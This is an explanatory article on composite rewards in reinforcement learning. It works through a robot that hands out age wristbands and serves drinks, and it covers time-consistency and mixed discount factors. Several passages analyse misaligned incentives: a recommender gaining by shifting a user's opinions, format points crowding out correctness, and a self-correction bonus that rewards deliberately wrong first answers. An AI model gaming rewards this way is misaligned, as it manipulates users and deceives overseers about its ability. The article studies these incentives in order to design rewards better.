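# Composite rewards over time: how an agent's incentives shift once early reward components have been paid out

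## Rewards, plans and what it means for a reward to be paid out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Designers often combine several reward components, usually by adding them, into a composite reward. In a long task, the agent may earn one component early and another later. Once nothing can change the early amount, only the later one still depends on what the agent does. An agent that plans ahead can take this into account from its first step, sometimes at the expense of the early goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the problem with a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to the people wearing them.

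### The agent and its rewards

An agent deals with its environment in steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, negative for a penalty) and passes to a new state. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Suppose a greenhouse robot waters plants in the morning and picks tomatoes in the afternoon, on one battery charge:

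| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Water every bed | 4 | Afternoon, low battery |
| Morning | Water half the beds | 3 | Afternoon, full battery |
| Afternoon, low battery | Pick the near row | 2 | End |
| Afternoon, low battery | Try for the far row | 6 or 0, equally likely | End |
| Afternoon, full battery | Pick the near row | 2 | End |
| Afternoon, full battery | Pick the far row | 6 | End |

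The total reward for the day is the morning's reward plus the afternoon's. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent compares policies by their expected totals. With a low battery, trying for the far row brings 3 on average, which beats the certain 2 from the near row. Watering every bed and then trying for the far row therefore has an expected total of 4 + 3 = 7, while watering half the beds and then picking the far row has an expected total of 3 + 6 = 9, which makes the second policy the best available.

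The value of a state is all the reward the agent can expect from that point on under a given policy, not just the reward from the next step. The low-battery afternoon has a value of 3 under a policy that tries for the far row and 2 under a policy that settles for the near one.

Many agents also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The two policies above are then worth 4 + 3γ and 3 + 6γ, which are equal at γ = 1/3. Below that, the robot does better to water every bed, and at γ = 0 it considers only the present step's reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the usual scale with γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end, and it can represent a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step. When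 the task's length is known, as it is here, γ can be 1.

### Composite rewards

The standard form of a composite reward is a weighted sum. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ,

where each Rᵢ is one component and wᵢ its weight. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, value splits in the same way: the value of a state is the weighted sum of the values that each component would give it under the same policy. One can therefore ask how much of what an agent expects comes from each component.

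Lunar Lander, one of their test environments, shows why designers use composite rewards. The agent is rewarded for landing a spacecraft on a pad and penalised for crashing and for using its engines. Smaller rewards encourage it to stay upright and move slowly towards the pad. The landing reward alone would describe the task, but it would leave out safety and engine use, and it would give an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists similar motives: helping the agent explore, bringing its behaviour closer to what people want, and balancing different goals. A robot that works for several people might add up a score from each of them, and one with a job in stages, like the greenhouse robot, might get a separate reward for each stage.

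Composite rewards are also common in training language models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a language-model agent whose reward combines feedback on individual steps, such as penalties for badly formatted tool calls, with rewards for finishing quickly and for performance on the task.

Summing reward components lets an agent trade one off against another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a tool-using language model, gives correct answers a weight of 1.00 and adds components for things like low cost and valid actions. These can crowd out correctness, because points for looking like a good agent are easier to earn than points for being right. For reasons like this, some designers avoid a plain sum. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), which concerns machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnets, combines its components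 with a weighted "SmoothMax" function. A parameter of this function controls how widely the learning signal spreads across the components.

An agent can trade one reward component against another within a single step, but when components are settled at different stages of a task, their order also matters. The early component is the part of the reward settled in an earlier stage, which in the greenhouse is the reward for watering. The later component is the part settled in a later stage, which is the reward for picking.

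A component is paid out once no future action can change its amount, regardless of when the agent receives the score. If a sensor measures the soil at noon and the program reports the score in the evening, the watering component is paid out at noon. But if a gardener inspects the beds in the evening and the robot could still water them at three o'clock, the component stays open all afternoon, even though the "watering" stage ended hours earlier.

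### Reward received and reward to come

At any step t, the agent's expected total for the whole task has two parts:

expected total = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵗ⁻²rₜ₋₁) + γᵗ⁻¹ × V(sₜ)

The bracket holds the rewards already received, and V(sₜ), the value of the current state, is the expected future reward. The bracket is the same for every action still open to the agent, so it cannot affect which action is best. If the robot watered every bed, its afternoon options total 4 + 2 = 6 for the near row and 4 + 3 = 7 for the far row. The difference is 1, and it would still be 1 if the robot had received 400 points or a penalty in the morning.

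Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, exclude past rewards from their definition of value by setting the expected reward of every past step to zero. Some training methods also exclude the reward that came before an action when they credit that action. A policy-gradient method makes an action more or less probable according to the reward that went with it, and in its simplest form it credits every action with the reward of the whole episode, including reward from before the action. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* shows that the terms for this earlier reward average out to zero. The probabilities of the available actions sum to one, so making one action more probable makes the others less probable overall, and when the same earlier reward multiplies all these changes, they cancel on average. In any finite sample the terms only add noise, so some methods drop them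 and use "reward-to-go", the reward from the action onward. The MiniMax-M2 agent, whose runs can reach 192,000 tokens, trains on reward-to-go for this reason.

MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of a reward component by how much the agent's preferred action would change if that component were removed. A component can contribute a great deal of value and still have little influence, because the agent would collect nearly the same amount whatever it did. Once a component has been paid out, it contributes the same amount under every remaining action, so its influence is exactly zero.

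Past actions still affect the future through the state they leave behind. The morning's work left the robot with a low battery, which limits what it can do in the afternoon.

Earlier events can also matter through the reward itself. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present state and action. The greenhouse reward would be history-dependent if picking the far row earned 6 points only on days when every bed had been watered. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose goal is to shear a sheep for wool. A single image of the game may not show whether the agent has done this, so one reward model for the game takes the last several frames as input.

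The split between past and future also holds here, in a more general form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) starts from preferences over whole histories and assumes four standard axioms of rational choice, which together guarantee that a numerical utility can represent those preferences. The reward for a new event can then be defined as the change in utility it brings, u(history with the event) − u(history before it). Utility accumulated so far is again a fixed starting point, but the size of each later change may depend on everything that came before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which restricts how adding an event to the start of two histories may change the preference between them.

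### Time-consistency

An agent is time-consistent if, on reaching a later step, it still prefers what it earlier planned to do there. Lattimore and Hutter state the condition for agents that may weigh future rewards differently as they age. The weights are time-consistent if, for any two steps and in every environment, the best policy by the earlier step's weights and the best policy by the later step's weights choose the same action in every situation that can arise from the later step onward.

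In an everyday example of inconsistent preferences over time, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal. With a factor of γ per day, the choice always depends on whether 110γ is more than 100, because the shared 30-day delay multiplies both values by γ³⁰.

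The greenhouse robot is time-consistent, which means only that its actions match its plan. In the morning it plans to try for the far row if its battery is low in the afternoon, since 3 is more than 2, and in the afternoon the same comparison leads to the same choice. By then its choices depend only on the picking component, but that was already true of the afternoon choices in its morning plan. The robot that waters half the beds for the sake of the tomatoes is also time-consistent, even if its owner wanted all the beds watered.

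### Changed behaviour, changed preferences and changed rewards

An agent that waters the beds in the morning and ignores them in the afternoon usually has the same goals all day. One policy can prescribe different behaviour in different states, and different components of one reward function can matter at different moments. MacGlashan and colleagues recorded such a shift in a simulated two-legged walker that crossed obstacles under a fixed reward function. The reward for moving forward dominated its decisions for most of one run, but the penalty for falling dominated when the walker was about to drop into a pit and again when it got stuck.

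To check whether an agent's preferences have changed, one can compare how it ranks two complete days at different times. In the morning, the greenhouse robot ranks "half the beds, far row" (9 points) above "every bed, near row" (6 points). In the afternoon, with every bed watered and its battery low, it ranks them the same way, but its available options have changed because the 9-point day is now out of reach.

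When preferences change, the ranking itself changes, as with the person who reverses the choice between $100 and $110. The preferences may also belong to someone the agent serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models cases where a person's score for the same event depends on their state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. In one example, Bob initially gives seeing conspiracy theories a score of minus 100, but exposure to them changes his score to plus 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy over more than two steps is to convert him, whereas a system that uses his initial scores throughout leaves him alone. The early component of a composite reward can stop affecting the decision without any such change in anyone's preferences.

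Replacement is a different case, in which someone removes one reward function and installs another. If at noon the greenhouse owner deletes the reward for picking and installs one for sweeping the floor, the agent's afternoon behaviour is rewarded by a function that was not in force in the morning. A composite reward needs no change at noon, because the sum covers both stages from the beginning. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore treat a "seamless transition" between reward functions as a separate goal from making a reward depend on events. Changing the weights of reward components during training is closer to replacement. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, varies the weights of four components as training proceeds. One of them, a signal for making something happen, stays available throughout, so a change in its weight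 is a training decision and does not mean that the component has been paid out within a task.

All of these calculations assume that the agent is a capable planner, meaning that it knows how its actions affect the world, can work out the expected reward of each policy and follows the policy with the highest total. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same assumption by letting their agent know and use the true model of its environment. Real systems fall short of this to varying degrees. Murphy points out that exact planning is often intractable when there are many possible states, and a neural network trained on samples of experience may never come across the policy that a perfect planner would choose. The analysis covers the ideal planner first, and later how well the results fit trained networks.

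## Why the later component can take over from the first step

The greenhouse robot watered fewer beds because a full battery was worth more to it in the afternoon. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's wristband example, the early choice instead determines which people the robot can earn points from in the later stage.

### The robot at the door and at the bar

A concert venue sells alcohol in a country where the minimum age to buy it is 18. Adults and minors both attend, and all of them want to drink. A robot at the entrance hands out wristbands marked "18 and over". Later in the evening, the same robot works at the bar, where it should serve only people wearing a wristband.

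The formal model covers a single attendee at these two steps. The attendee is equally likely to be an adult or a minor, and the robot sees only which of the two they look like. This appearance is correct two-thirds of the time for both adults and minors. At the door, the robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which always leads to the right decision. If the robot decides without asking, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the attendee's ID. If the human finds a mistake, they remove the wristband or supply the missing one, and the robot gets a penalty. At the bar, the robot decides whether to serve the attendee.

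The early component gives −1 for each mistake a human catches and −1 for each request for ID, because the venue does not want to bother its guests. The later component gives +1 for serving someone with a wristband, −1 for serving someone without one, and 0 for serving nobody. The composite reward is their sum.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's Proposition 6 describes the best policy for each component and for the sum:

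- With the early component alone, the robot gives wristbands to exactly those people who look like adults, and it never asks for ID.
- With the later component alone, it serves exactly those people who have a wristband.
- With the sum, it gives a wristband to everyone, and a drink to everyone who still has the wristband at the bar.

### The proof of Proposition 6

When an attendee reaches the bar, the robot has already received the early component, so only the drinks reward can vary. The robot can earn 1 point by serving an attendee who has a wristband, but if the attendee has none, it does best not to serve them and earns 0. The expected later reward of each action at the door is therefore the probability that the attendee reaches the bar with a wristband after that action.

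| Attendee looks like | Action at the door | Expected early reward | Expected later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | Give a wristband | −1/300 | 299/300 | 298/300 |
| An adult | Refuse | −2/300 | 2/300 | 0 |
| An adult | Ask for ID | −1 | 200/300 | −100/300 |
| A minor | Give a wristband | −2/300 | 298/300 | 296/300 |
| A minor | Refuse | −1/300 | 1/300 | 0 |
| A minor | Ask for ID | −1 | 100/300 | −200/300 |

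In the first row, someone who looks like an adult is really a minor with probability 1/3, and a human checks with probability 1/100, so the robot gets a penalty with probability 1/300. When that happens, the human also takes the wristband away, so the wristband reaches the bar with probability 299/300. Refusing totals exactly 0 in both halves of the table because, whenever a human catches a wrongful refusal, the robot loses 1 point at the door, but the attendee gets a wristband and the robot earns the point back at the bar.

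Under the early column alone, the best policy is the careful one, which gives wristbands to people who look like adults and refuses everyone else. Half of all attendees look like adults, so the careful policy has an expected total of ½ × 298/300 + ½ × 0 = 149/300. Giving everyone a wristband has an expected total of ½ × 298/300 + ½ × 296/300 = 99/100. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare these two totals. No policy does better than giving everyone a wristband, since giving one has the highest total in both halves of the table.

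The later column also favours giving a wristband in both halves, so at the door the robot with the composite reward acts exactly like a robot that maximises the drinks reward alone. Proposition 6 covers the drinks-only robot's behaviour only at the bar, where it looks harmless. If that robot also works at the door, it gives wristbands to children, and adding the early component does not prevent this.

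If 500 of 1,000 attendees are minors, about 335 adults and 165 minors reach the bar with a wristband under the careful policy, and the expected number of penalties is 3.3. If everyone gets a wristband, all 500 adults and 495 of the minors reach the bar with one, and the expected number of penalties is 5. The robot then serves 495 more drinks and incurs 1.7 more expected penalties.

### The early reward is past, and the wristbands are still there

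Two different facts explain the robot's behaviour in the two stages.

At the bar, the robot ignores the early component because it has been paid out. This does no harm by itself, because a robot that cares only about drinks at that point serves people with wristbands and turns the others away, as the venue asked.

At the door, the robot can still avoid the early component's penalties, and it counts each one at full value. It accepts more penalties because a wristband creates a chance to earn a point later. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the standard model of reinforcement learning, describes this need to trade immediate reward against delayed reward as a basic feature of such problems.

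Removing the early component would change nothing at the door or at the bar, so by the measure of MacGlashan and colleagues it has no influence in either place. At the door this is because the later component outweighs it, and at the bar it is because the early component contributes the same amount whatever the robot does.

Changing when the reward is given does not solve the problem. Without discounting, every number in the table would stay the same if the venue kept its checks at the door but added up the penalties at closing time.

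The two stages are still connected, because the robot has to predict what it will do at the bar to decide what to do at the door. It correctly predicts that it will serve everyone with a wristband. If it expected to refuse people who looked too young, it would gain nothing by giving them wristbands.

### The takeover condition

The same comparison works for any task with two stages. Let a be the action that is best for the early component, and let b be some other action. Write E(a) and E(b) for the early reward the agent expects from each, and L(a) and L(b) for the later reward it expects if it acts as well as it can from then on. The agent prefers b when

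L(b) − L(a) > E(a) − E(b).

The later component takes over when the early action changes expected later reward by more than it changes early reward, and in the opposite direction. For an attendee who looks like a minor, a is refusing and b is giving a wristband. The later gain is 298/300 − 1/300 = 297/300, and the early loss is 2/300 − 1/300 = 1/300. For an attendee who looks like an adult, giving a wristband is best for both components, so they don't conflict.

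Only differences between actions enter the condition, so paying the robot 1,000 points for turning up at the door would not make it careful.

If the components have weights w₁ and w₂ and the later one arrives a step later, the condition becomes

γ × w₂ × [L(b) − L(a)] > w₁ × [E(a) − E(b)].

With equal weights, the wristband robot becomes careful only if γ is below 1/297, or about 0.003. At γ = 0, it ignores the bar. *MONA* (2025) develops a related idea into a training method.

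L depends on how the agent will act later, so changing the weights requires some caution. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the values they compute for each component hold for one policy and do not show what would happen if the agent optimised again under new weights. In the wristband example, however, L can be rescaled, because serving only people with wristbands is the best policy at the bar for any positive weight on the drinks reward.

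The condition can also be applied to rewards that people use in practice. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method in which a language model answers a question twice and the training reward covers both attempts. To stop the model from settling into a habit of not correcting itself, the designers add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is ideally greater than 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, the two attempts count equally and α is 2. The totals are then:

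| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that was sure of getting the second answer right would do best to get the first one wrong on purpose, because it would lose 1 point early and gain 2 later. This is less attractive if a right first answer makes a right second answer more likely, but the planner still prefers a wrong first answer as long as the increase in probability is less than (α − 1)/(α + 1), which is one third when α is 2. Even when this strategy earns more expected reward, a model in training may never discover it, and other parts of the training may discourage it.

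The bonus here depends on history, so the early action affects the later reward through the reward function itself, whereas the greenhouse robot's early action affected it through the battery. The condition covers both cases because L includes every way the first action can change later reward.

### When the early action cannot affect the later stage

If the early action has no effect on later reward, L(a) and L(b) are equal and the left side of the condition is zero, so the agent has no reason to accept any early loss. *Immediate Reward*, part of a survey of reinforcement learning, describes the general case, in which actions do not influence the next state and the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest immediate reward in each state.

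Suppose human staff check everyone's ID and issue the wristbands, while the robot only records whether it would have given one. A human compares 1% of its records with the attendee's real age, and the robot gets a penalty for each mistake found. Half of the attendees now reach the bar with a wristband whatever the robot does. The careful policy has an expected total of ½ − 1/300 = 149/300, the same as before, but approving everyone has an expected total of only ½ − 1/200 = 148.5/300. The robot is therefore careful, even though the rewards for mistakes and drinks are unchanged. At the bar, its only remaining incentive is still the reward for drinks, which shows that an early component can be paid out without distorting anything.

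Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for this that needs no numbers. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision or variable to the things it affects, and some of the variables are rewards. An agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting more reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. Their theorem concerns a single decision, but it applies at the door once the robot's policy at the bar is settled. The path there is:

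door decision → wristband → drinks reward

Letting staff issue the wristbands removes the first arrow. The venue could instead remove the second by rewarding the robot for every drink, with or without a wristband. The robot would then be careful at the door, since wristbands would no longer increase its reward, but it would serve everyone at the bar, which the wristband requirement was meant to prevent.

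Everitt and colleagues give an example of a similar problem in a system that recommends posts to a user. The system earns reward for clicks, and its posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system may therefore gain by shaping those opinions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then have no effect on the reward, although the choice of posts still does.

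Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the difficulty in terms of riggable events, which are events whose probability the agent's policy can change. Having a wristband is clearly riggable, because the robot can raise its probability from 1/300 to 298/300 for someone who looks like a minor. Their remedies leave the robot in charge of wristbands but change the reward, either by making it depend on a counterfactual condition that the robot cannot influence or by adding corrective rewards.

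Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. The diagram is the same whether humans at a venue check 1% of attendees or 90%, but the robot gives everyone a wristband in the first case and is careful in the second. Finding where its behaviour changes requires the takeover condition.

### How far the obvious repairs would have to go

A designer who saw this robot at work would probably first try making penalties heavier or checks more frequent. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not calculate how large those changes would have to be, but the thresholds below follow from the probabilities and rewards in their paper. Most of the thresholds concern attendees who look like minors, because at the original settings the robot already treats the others as the careful policy would.

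If the whole early component is multiplied by k, each penalty and each request for ID subtracts k points. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like a minor then loses k/300 at the door compared with refusing, and still gains 297/300 at the bar. The robot becomes careful only if k is more than 297.

A natural choice, k = 100, is not nearly large enough. Humans catch only one mistake in a hundred, so multiplying by 100 makes the average penalty one full point per mistake. But for someone who looks like a minor, giving a wristband would still have an expected total of 98/300, compared with −99/300 for refusing.

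The result is different if the designer raises only the penalty for mistakes and leaves the penalty for asking for ID at 1. The robot still gives everyone a wristband while the mistake penalty is 249 or less. Above 249 it asks people who look like minors for ID, and above 399 it also asks people who look like adults. It never refuses people based on their looks alone. Once the mistake penalty passes 399, all the wristbands are correct, but every guest has to show ID, which the venue wanted to avoid.

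When the penalty is between 249 and 300, the robot also asks for ID, which neither component would favour on its own. With a penalty of 270, the early component alone favours refusing people who look like minors, because the expected loss is 0.90, compared with 1 for asking. The drinks reward alone favours giving them a wristband. The sum of the two favours asking, because this avoids the risk of a penalty and still lets the robot earn a point from those who turn out to be adults. A composite reward can therefore distort an early choice without producing the choice that the later component alone would favour.

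Humans could also check more attendees. If they check each attendee with probability q, raising q increases the robot's penalties and reduces the number of wrongly issued wristbands that reach the bar. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like a minor has an expected early reward of −2q/3 and an expected later reward of 1 − 2q/3, for a total of 1 − 4q/3. Refusing still totals 0. The robot therefore becomes careful only if humans check more than 75% of attendees, which is most of the work it was supposed to save them.

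At the original settings, the robot would still give wristbands to minors even if it could always tell someone's age by looking. Giving a wristband to a known minor carries an expected penalty of 0.01 and brings 0.99 at the bar, for a total of 0.98, while refusing brings 0. Perfect judgement does lower the thresholds, to a weight of 99 or a check rate of 50%, because giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is then certain to be a mistake.

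In the original model, each attendee has at most one drink. If the evening is longer and each person with a wristband buys n drinks, with the robot earning a point for each, a wristband is worth n points. The penalty for a mistake stays the same, so the required weight rises to 297n.

All these changes can be combined in one formula, keeping the original two-in-three reliability of looks. When a human checks an attendee, the wristband ends up correct whatever the robot decided, so the robot's decision affects the bar only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like a minor therefore brings an extra n(1 − q) in later reward. Its early cost, compared with refusing, is kq/3. The robot is careful when

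k > 3n(1 − q)/q.

| Attendees checked by humans | Required weight, 1 drink | Required weight, 3 drinks | Required weight, 5 drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 | 891 | 1,485 |
| 10% | 27 | 81 | 135 |
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 45 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The weight has to exceed the figure in the table. Combining the two repairs requires a much smaller weight, and far fewer checks, than using either repair alone. If guests buy one drink each and the venue checks a quarter of them, a weight just above 9 is enough. But the designer must know how long the later stage will last. If the venue sets the weight to 10 and guests start to buy two drinks each, the threshold rises to 18 and the robot will give wristbands to everyone again.

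Checking more attendees without raising the weight also works less well as the evening gets longer. At k = 1, humans must check more than 3n/(3n + 1) of attendees, which is 90% for three drinks and about 94% for five.

The number n can also be an average. If only one in ten people with a wristband bought a drink, the required weight at the original check rate would be 29.7. The robot would be careful without any repair only if it expected fewer than one drink for every 297 wristbands.

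Discounting limits the effect of a long later stage, but the effect remains large. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of drinks, one at every step after the door, is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99 points, so the required weight never rises above 297 × 99 = 29,403.

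## When an agent breaks its own plan

The wristband robot gives everyone a wristband at the door and later refuses to serve anyone who reaches the bar without one. If a human has taken a teenager's wristband away, the robot turns down someone it approved earlier. It is still following the plan it made at the door, though it may look as if it has changed its mind. Any agent that maximises a plain sum of rewards with a single discount factor also follows its original plan. An agent can break its plan when the reward components have different discount factors, or when the total is not a plain sum.

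### Why one discount factor keeps plans intact

The argument goes back to Richard Bellman, who first formulated the theory of these decision problems in the 1950s. Suppose an agent has made the best possible plan, reaches state s at step t, and finds that some other way of continuing has a higher value than the planned one. The original plan could then have included a switch to the better continuation at s. This would have raised its expected total by

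P(reaching s at step t) × γᵗ⁻¹ × (value of the better continuation − value of the planned one).

Rewards received before s cancel out. All three factors are positive, so the original plan was not the best, which contradicts the assumption.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the equation that expresses this idea:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)].

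To choose its action, the agent needs only the value of the next state, which the same equation defines. If the task has no fixed end and the discount factor is constant, the agent can also ignore the time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) states the standard result that policies which always take the same action in the same state are then sufficient.

If the wristband robot planned to refuse everyone at the bar, its expected total per attendee would fall from 0.99 to −0.005. It therefore plans to serve people with wristbands, and at the bar it still prefers to do so. Its apparent aim shifts from handing out wristbands to selling drinks, but both were part of the same plan.

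A designer could double the weight of the drinks reward without making the robot inconsistent, as long as the robot uses the same weights at the door and at the bar. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weights have this property. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

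dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t from k onward.

The weights can all grow or shrink together as the agent ages without changing how it ranks plans, but their ratios must stay fixed. The ratios do stay fixed for an agent that counts all rewards up to step 100 and none afterwards, but not for one that always counts only the next 100 steps, because its horizon keeps moving.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, uses a glass of champagne on 26 September to distinguish the effect of a date from the effect of its distance. A person may value the champagne highly because that day is their birthday, and this reason is as strong in March as in August. They may also discount it because it is far away, and this reason weakens as the date approaches. Strotz shows that if discounting depends on distance in time, only a constant rate guarantees that people keep to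 their plans.

### The procrastinator's two discount factors

Replacing an agent's reward function can upset its plans, and so can some penalties for side effects, but different discount factors are enough. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work pays 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

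| Plan | Calculation | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

Playing once is the best plan because today's play is worth 0.5 and today's work only 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so the agent plans to work tomorrow. But the next day, the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again. If the agent makes a new plan every day, it plays each day and intends to start work the next. It therefore plays forever, which had the lowest value in the table on the first day, 1.00.

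Different discount factors would not make the wristband robot break its plan, because only its drinks reward is still open at the bar. An agent can reverse its plan only if at least two components are still open at a later choice and their relative weights have changed since it made the plan.

*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* describes the same problem in an agent with a long-term and a short-term reward, and considers giving both rewards the same discount factor. This would make Pitis's agent consistent, but its best plan would be to play forever, because play gives more reward than work on any single day.

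### Naive, committed and sophisticated planners

The agent that plays forever is naive, meaning that it makes each plan as if it were going to follow it. Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees that they would break their plan. The first is precommitment, which means removing future options or attaching a penalty to them. He gives the example of savings schemes with poor returns, which people may join because the money is hard to get out. The second is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow. People who plan this way are often called sophisticated.

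Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the three types of planner behave differently. At step 1, an agent weights the rewards of steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights those of steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses between a reward of 3 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3.

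| Planner | What it does | Rewards | Value by the step-1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Continues and binds itself to wait at step 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 4 immediately | 4 | 8 |
| Naive | Continues, then takes the 3 at step 2 | 1, 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The naive agent continues because it expects a value of 9. But at step 2, taking the 3 is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and waiting is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so it takes the 3. The sophisticated agent works backwards from this later choice, sees that continuing would bring 5, and takes the 4.

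Naive agents can also sacrifice something early for a later reward that they never collect. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) studies present-biased agents, which multiply every cost and reward beyond the current step by a number β below 1. Suppose β is ½ and a project has a first stage that costs 1, a second stage that costs 4 and a final reward of 7. At the start, the agent counts a total cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so it begins. After the first stage, it counts the second stage at its full cost of 4 but still counts the reward as 3.5, so it gives up, having incurred a cost of 1 for no reward.

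Present bias is a case of two discount factors. The weights 1, β, β, β, … equal (1 − β) times 1, 0, 0, 0, … plus β times 1, 1, 1, 1, …. The agent therefore behaves as if it added two scaled copies of the same reward, one with a discount factor of 0 and the other with a discount factor of 1.

Sophistication does not always solve the problem. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward that grows the longer it waits: ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. The agent values only rewards at the current step and the next one. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. For a sophisticated agent, Lattimore and Hutter look for a policy that the agent would not want to depart from at any step, given its choices at the other steps. They find two, one that collects at every odd step and one that collects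 at every even step. The first brings ½ and the second ⅔, but both meet the definition, so it does not determine which one the agent should follow.

The same difficulty arises in Pitis's example, where two patterns of behavior are each stable once the agent expects them. If the agent expects to play on all later days whatever it does now, its best response is to play today, so even an agent that understands its own weakness perfectly may play forever. But if it expects to work from tomorrow on as long as it keeps to that plan, and to play forever after the first lapse, then on each later day it chooses between working, worth 3.00, and lapsing, worth 1.00. It therefore works, as it planned on the first day.

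Precommitment is more dependable here. A fine of just over 0.2 for each day of play after the first would make work the better choice on all those days, and the agent would never have to pay it. Strotz thinks people precommit less often than this reasoning suggests because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so also value keeping their options open.

Small inconsistencies do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper limit on how much a naive agent can lose, measured by its original weights, when its weights change from step to step. The limit depends on the sum of those changes, so rounding errors in a constant discount factor cannot cause serious procrastination.

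### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether any method of combining components with different discount factors could avoid the procrastinator's problem. He treats each component as a set of preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from it. He then sets out four axioms:

1. The preferences, both of each component and of the whole, obey the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern rules for rational choice under uncertainty.
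2. They are dynamically consistent. An agent prefers one future policy to another before taking an action exactly when it still prefers it afterwards.
3. If every component is indifferent between two prospects, so is the whole.
4. The method works for any components that satisfy the first two axioms, and every component can affect the result.

The theorem shows that no combined preference satisfies all four axioms when there are three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

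The proof calculates the combined value in two ways. Axioms 1 and 3 imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the component values plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that every value, including the combined value, equals an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows, as in Bellman's equation.

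Now take two policies that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their later values according to components 1 and 2. The immediate rewards cancel. Splitting the combined value into components before discounting gives the left side of the following equation, and discounting it before splitting gives the right side:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

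Here γ is the discount factor of the whole. If component 1 is indifferent between the policies but component 2 is not, D₁ is zero and the equation requires γ₂ = γ. For another pair of policies, where only component 2 is indifferent, it requires γ₁ = γ. So the two components must have the same discount factor, but axiom 4 allows their discount factors to differ.

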